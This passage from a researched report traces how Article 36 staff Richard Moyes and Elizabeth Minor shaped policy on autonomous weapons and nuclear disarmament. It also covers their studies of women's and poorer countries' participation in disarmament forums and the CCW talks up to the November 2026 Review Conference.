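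Support for the ban has since become firmer. In 2019 Brehm could quote the ICRC only as suggesting that ethical concerns "perhaps" ruled out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In October 2023 ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", in an appeal quoted in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. States have not followed. On 3 December 2026, about two weeks after the CCW's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called the need to revisit a specific prohibition "urgent".

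### Minor on target profiles and precision

In the 2021 podcast, Elizabeth Minor gave examples of how a target profile, which translates a human concept into sensor data, can match things the user did not mean to hit. Missile defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft for this reason, although crews normally use them under tight limits of time and place. She was more concerned about loitering munitions, which hover over an area and dive when they detect a particular radar signature, because something else with a matching signature may arrive while they are overhead.

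Uldduz Sohrabi, who hosted the episode, asked Minor about some governments' argument that more advanced profiles would make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. Minor replied that harm depends more on how armies use a weapon than on its technical qualities. A precision-guided 2,000-pound bomb can land exactly where its user intends and still destroy a whole building with everyone in it. She mentioned studies in which drone strikes hadn't reduced civilian harm, and had sometimes increased it, but didn't name them. Her examples show that precision doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, but they don't cover the case of a government that promises to use the more precise weapon in the same places and numbers as the old one.

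### Who is missing from disarmament meetings

Minor's most substantial research examined who takes part in disarmament meetings. At the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, all 17 experts invited to speak in one plenary session were men. Campaigners responded by asking men to refuse places on all-male panels. With funding from Norway's foreign ministry, Article 36 set out to measure how far women were underrepresented, and also studied the participation of poorer countries.

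Article 36's *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015) covers meetings of 13 forums between 2010 and 2014, including the CCW, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The researchers used participant lists for 195 countries and territories, counted delegates with titles such as "Mrs" or "Mme" as women, and assumed that the first name on each list was the head of the delegation. On average, 160 countries sent more men than women, another five sent no women, ten sent equal numbers and 19 sent more women than men. One country attended none of the meetings.

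Minor (2017), in *Missing Voices*, repeated the main averages and set beside them her figures for that year's UN negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty:

| Measure | 13 forums, 2010–2014 | Nuclear ban talks, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Women among country delegates | About a quarter | 31% |
| Country statements given by women | Less than a fifth | 29% |
| Delegations headed by a woman | 15% | 15% |
| Delegations made up only of men | Almost half | 31% |

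Minor considered the 2017 figures better than the earlier averages, but the share of delegations led by women was no larger. This matters because delegations led by women had more women among their other members, about a third compared with a quarter in those led by men. The data can't show why. Women leaders may choose more women, or the same foreign ministries may promote women at every level.

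Campaigners came closer to gender equality than governments but did not reach it. Of 143 civil society organisations, 54 sent only men and 29 sent only women, though about two fifths of their delegations had only one member and so could not be mixed.

The full study, *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums* (Minor, 2016), added interviews and found a similar pattern by wealth. Poorer countries were less likely to join treaties, attend meetings, speak or hold office, and they sent smaller delegations. Article 36's *State participation at the UN nuclear talks* gives the example of a UN working group on nuclear disarmament, where 15% of low-income countries spoke, compared with 40% of high-income ones. Presenting her findings in Geneva in *Building broad-based initiatives on disarmament and the protection of civilians*, Minor (2016) reported that participation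 was most equal at meetings on mines, cluster munitions and the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and that the CCW was one of the two least equal forums.

The counts have gaps, because lists with titles were missing for non-governmental organisations at 6 of the 13 forums and data on the sex of speakers for states were unusable at another 6. People on a list also don't always turn up. Minor's summaries differ on the share of delegations led by women. The 2016 report and *Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016), a note for delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention, give it as around a fifth, while the 2015 and 2017 papers give 15%. The main finding still holds, because the gap between men and women is far larger than this discrepancy.

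Minor wanted states and others to publish participation data regularly, and she wanted governments to adopt formal policies on women's representation. In the interviews, most state representatives called women's representation important, but only one reported a national policy, and some thought their country was doing well when the data showed otherwise. She also recommended that sponsors who pay for delegates' travel reserve half the money for women and withhold any of that half not spent on them. Progress without such measures is slow. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences, women's share rose from 17.8% in 2005 to 27.2% in 2015, and at that pace it would reach half in about 2039.

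It is less clear whether fuller attendance would produce better treaties. At the Geneva event, John Borrie of UNIDIR argued that people who think differently solve hard problems better together. Moyes cautioned that having more developing countries attend would not necessarily mean more voices for disarmament. Minor wrote that equal numbers would not guarantee women an equal hearing. Norwegian People's Aid's *Patterns of participation in multilateral disarmament forums* (2020) extended the count to cover 2015–2018.

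### Papers without a named author

Article 36 didn't always sign its work, so some of its early thinking on autonomous weapons has no identifiable author. *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a briefing paper that Article 36 gave to delegates in May 2014, names no author. It uses "proxy indicators" to mean the signs by which a weapon finds its target. Moyes later developed this idea into target profiles, and Brehm used the same term in 2019, so the term doesn't identify either of them as the paper's author.

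The title page of Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) has no author's name either. The paper proposes that a treaty require human control and that national weapon reviews check for it. Reviewers would ask what else a target profile might match and whether a commander could switch the weapon off, and they would repeat the review when the weapon's software changed. The paper uses the four elements that Moyes had published with Heather Roff, and refers to target profiles two years before his paper of that name. Moyes is the most likely author, but any colleague writing for Article 36 would have used the same material.

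There is slightly more evidence about who wrote the 2015 paper on women. Its first page credits only Article 36, but the post announcing it on the organisation's website has Minor's byline. Minor listed the 2016 report under her own name and the 2015 paper under Article 36's in the endnotes to her 2017 article. She may have regarded the earlier paper as joint work, or just copied the credit on the cover.

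## What the staff did in campaigns and UN talks

### Running Stop Killer Robots

Moyes also helped to run the campaign he was writing for, Stop Killer Robots. He coordinated it until 2024, according to his biography on Article 36's staff page, which gives no starting date. In January 2025 Nicole van Rooijen, who had spent more than a decade at the ICRC, became the coalition's executive director. Minor, who had worked at Article 36 for years, joined her as head of policy that August. Stop Killer Robots describes Minor's job as policy development, research and advocacy in international forums.

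As coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, Moyes had to speak for an alliance with hundreds of members, so its publications from that time are weak evidence of his own views. He also can't take sole credit for what it achieved.

Two footnotes in Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) are better evidence of his influence. The paper, published that November, outlines the treaty the coalition wanted. Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, prepared it with help from her students. She cites Moyes's *Target profiles*, published three months earlier, to support two proposals. One is that the treaty should cover every weapon that selects and strikes targets based on sensor inputs, so that a narrow definition doesn't leave out any troublesome technology. The other is that it could ban weapons that target people.

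Docherty's outline also has the same general structure as the one Moyes published that month. Both combine bans on weapons that people can't control with duties that apply to all others. Docherty adds a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, in policing as well as war. Her footnotes don't credit Moyes with the structure. Given the timing, either could have got the idea from the other, or it could have come out of conversations among campaigners.

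She argued that a machine lacks the judgement to weigh proportionality, and that it might be unjust to hold a person liable for a system beyond their control. Moyes had doubts about both arguments. She was also more tentative about weapons that target people, writing that the treaty "could" prohibit them in the same month that Article 36 called for an outright ban. The Stop Killer Robots coalition later hardened its position, calling for a treaty that ensures meaningful human control over all weapons and bans both systems that people can't properly control and systems that target people.

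The footnotes show that Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, read Moyes's paper and used it within three months. That is better evidence of his influence than a claim in his own biography, but Docherty was not a detached observer. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 belong to the same campaign, and Paddy Walker, a member of Article 36's board, co-chairs Human Rights Watch's London committee. The footnotes show influence only on campaigners, who already wanted a treaty.

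### Elizabeth Minor and the nuclear ban treaty

Minor's clearest claim to have changed international law concerns nuclear weapons. She took part in ICAN's campaign, and according to her biography at Stop Killer Robots, she and colleagues successfully pressed at the 2017 negotiations for provisions on helping victims and repairing environmental damage.

The treaty contains both. Under Article 6, a member state must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and provide for their social and economic inclusion. It must also take steps to clean up contaminated areas under its control. Article 7 requires members that are able to help affected members to do so, and gives any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to assist them.

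That last responsibility has no practical effect for now, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear devices, is a member and Russia is not, so the treaty places the first duty on the country that suffered the tests. Minor's side can reply that victims need help from the government where they live, whoever caused the harm, and that a shared duty gives that government grounds to ask other members for money.

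Campaigners already had a model for these provisions in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which requires its members to assist victims and clear contaminated ground. Nash, Moyes and Boillot had all worked on that convention, so it is plausible that Article 36's staff argued for similar duties in the nuclear treaty and knew how to draft them. The treaty includes the duties they wanted, but its text doesn't show how many governments wanted the same thing before Minor or anyone else spoke to them. The only accounts of Minor's part come from organisations she has worked for.

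### Advising governments and taking their money

Moyes also serves on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, according to Article 36's staff page. Article 36 criticised the same ministry's doctrine on autonomous weapons in 2013.

The panel is advisory, so its members can argue with officials but don't make policy. A critic on the panel may be able to raise an objection before the ministry commits itself. The ministry can point to a well-known campaigner among its advisers when it defends a policy he opposes. Membership alone doesn't show that Moyes changed British policy or that the work softened his views. When he and Guyot called in March 2026 for a halt to AI target recommendations, they made no exception for Britain.

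Besides DeepMind and the European governments that have supported it, Article 36 lists as funders Canada's Department of National Defence, the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, the Open Society Foundations and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. It states that its work "is independent of its funders and civil society partners", and that they don't necessarily agree with its positions, or it with theirs. The list has no dates or amounts, so it doesn't show who paid for the work on autonomous weapons or how much Article 36 depended on any one funder.

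Some of these governments wanted much the same thing as Article 36. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) names Austria and Ireland among seven states that formally proposed negotiations in October 2026. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work and favours a treaty, counted Norway and Ireland among the leaders of the effort. Austria, Ireland and Norway have all funded Article 36.

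Funding from these governments doesn't mean that they bought Article 36's opinions. Governments often pay for work they already agree with, and Article 36 also took money from a British government that opposed it on autonomous weapons. But when Austria or Ireland repeats an argument that Article 36 has made, a reader can't assume that Article 36 persuaded that government, which may have funded the group because it already agreed.

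### The draft text, 2025 to September 2026

In 2023 the members of the CCW told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They had not agreed that the instrument would be a treaty. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, presented a draft at each session and revised it afterwards, so delegates called it the "rolling text".

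Before the March 2025 session, Article 36 circulated a briefing on the draft, titled *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*. The briefing names no author. Moyes and Minor both worked at Article 36 at the time. Article 36 thought the draft was moving in the right direction and that states could already use it as a basis for negotiating. It liked the draft's brevity because it wanted a short set of core rules to which states could later add operational detail. It also wanted to keep the link between human control and obeying the law.

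Article 36 found two large gaps in the draft. It didn't clearly require users to understand a weapon and what it might do where they meant to use it. It also had too little on weapons that target people, which risk bias against particular groups and raise legal and ethical problems of their own. The draft limited some uses to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Article 36 saw this rule as an attempt to deal with the problem of targeting people, but wanted states to give that problem more thought.

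Article 36 had a smaller objection to the draft's description of an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination", which it worried a reader might take to mean a single physical object. In practice, a sensor in one place can feed software in another, which directs a weapon in a third. Under the narrower reading, a state could claim that such a system was a network and not an autonomous weapon.

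By the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the draft contained much that Moyes had asked for since 2019. Docherty described it to delegates on 1 September in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft provided for limits on the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and someone had to be able to switch the weapon off. The draft still did not ban weapons that target people, which ICRC (2026) asked for in a working paper for the session. Docherty also wanted this ban, but said it could wait for negotiations and urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

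Stop Killer Robots (2026) took a similar line in a briefing that month, asking states to ensure that the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". Minor had been head of policy for a year, so she probably contributed to this advice, although the surviving evidence shows only that she held the job. The coalition had reason to defend a draft that lacked one of its main demands. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later more than 70 held that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's own monitoring team. The count therefore comes from an interested party, but the team links to the statements it relies on. Reopening the draft to add a ban would have given opponents a chance to remove other parts.

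They removed parts of it anyway. The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September. In an AFP story published by The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the report. Human Rights Watch was milder in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judging that the group's report didn't reflect all the progress states had made but was still enough to start negotiations.

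The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, which is the number of countries that have ratified the CCW. Consensus in the CCW means that nobody objected, so the figure doesn't mean that 128 governments supported rules on autonomous weapons.

Article 36 did get the change it wanted to "integrated combination". The adopted report drops the word "integrated" and refers only to weapons and technical parts "operating together". Aurel Sari examined the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A June 2026 draft had still required components to be "functionally integrated", which he thought covered only those that a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks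 many more parts of a military network might count under the new wording, simply because they can help find or strike a target. States might then have to review the legality of those parts under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

The timing gives little support for crediting Article 36 with this change, because the idea of integration stayed in the draft for more than a year after the briefing. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Article 36 may have been one of several influences on the change, or the chair may simply have wanted words that nobody would oppose.

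The definition became narrower in another way. The November 2024 draft covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage a target", a description Article 36 had approved of. The adopted version refers to weapons that identify, select *and* engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. On a literal reading, it leaves out a weapon that can choose among targets but not identify them, and one that can only disable equipment. Moyes's proposed treaty would cover both if they applied force based on sensor data.

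States also differ about what the agreed words require. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant, direct human control. The delegate added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey could therefore accept the wording on human control while rejecting almost everything Article 36 wanted it to lead to.

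Many governments now talk about human control, a subject Article 36 did a great deal to introduce. The main difficulty in measuring what the group achieved is that the spread of the phrase does not prove that it changed any government's position. A government may adopt the words because its own lawyers reached the same view, because the ICRC persuaded it, or because the words are vague enough to fit the policy it already had. Better evidence would be a government that changed its position after meeting Article 36's staff, ideally with an official who said that the meeting was the reason.

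### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. The proposal from Austria, Ireland and five other states would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027 to write a new protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

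Such numbers count for little in a body that works by consensus. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Løvold describes how the majority made concessions through Friday night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft on the screen still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both expressions were gone, and states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

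Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, so he writes as a supporter of the treaty that failed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, similarly describes a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Van Rooijen said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

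The outcome fell well short of what Moyes and Minor had worked for. Moyes and Guyot had asked in March for negotiations to begin at this conference, but none did. Moyes's treaty structure depends on combining prohibitions with positive obligations, and the new mandate doesn't commit states to either. Minor's coalition had wanted states to carry the draft forward intact, but states weakened it and then declined to negotiate on it. The campaigners still have an agreed set of elements, the first the CCW has produced, and a majority that has publicly said it wants binding rules. Either could be useful if states negotiate later, though Russia or the United States can still block a binding agreement within the CCW.

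Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Nash had given the same advice about deadlocked disarmament talks in 2014, and Article 36's staff had seen this approach produce treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Outside the CCW, willing states could restore the prohibitions that disappeared on the last night, though probably without Russia and the United States, two of the countries whose weapons they most want to restrain. A smaller step would be to adopt the common policy language that Moyes had proposed in 2019, and the seven states behind the October proposal would be natural candidates to do so.
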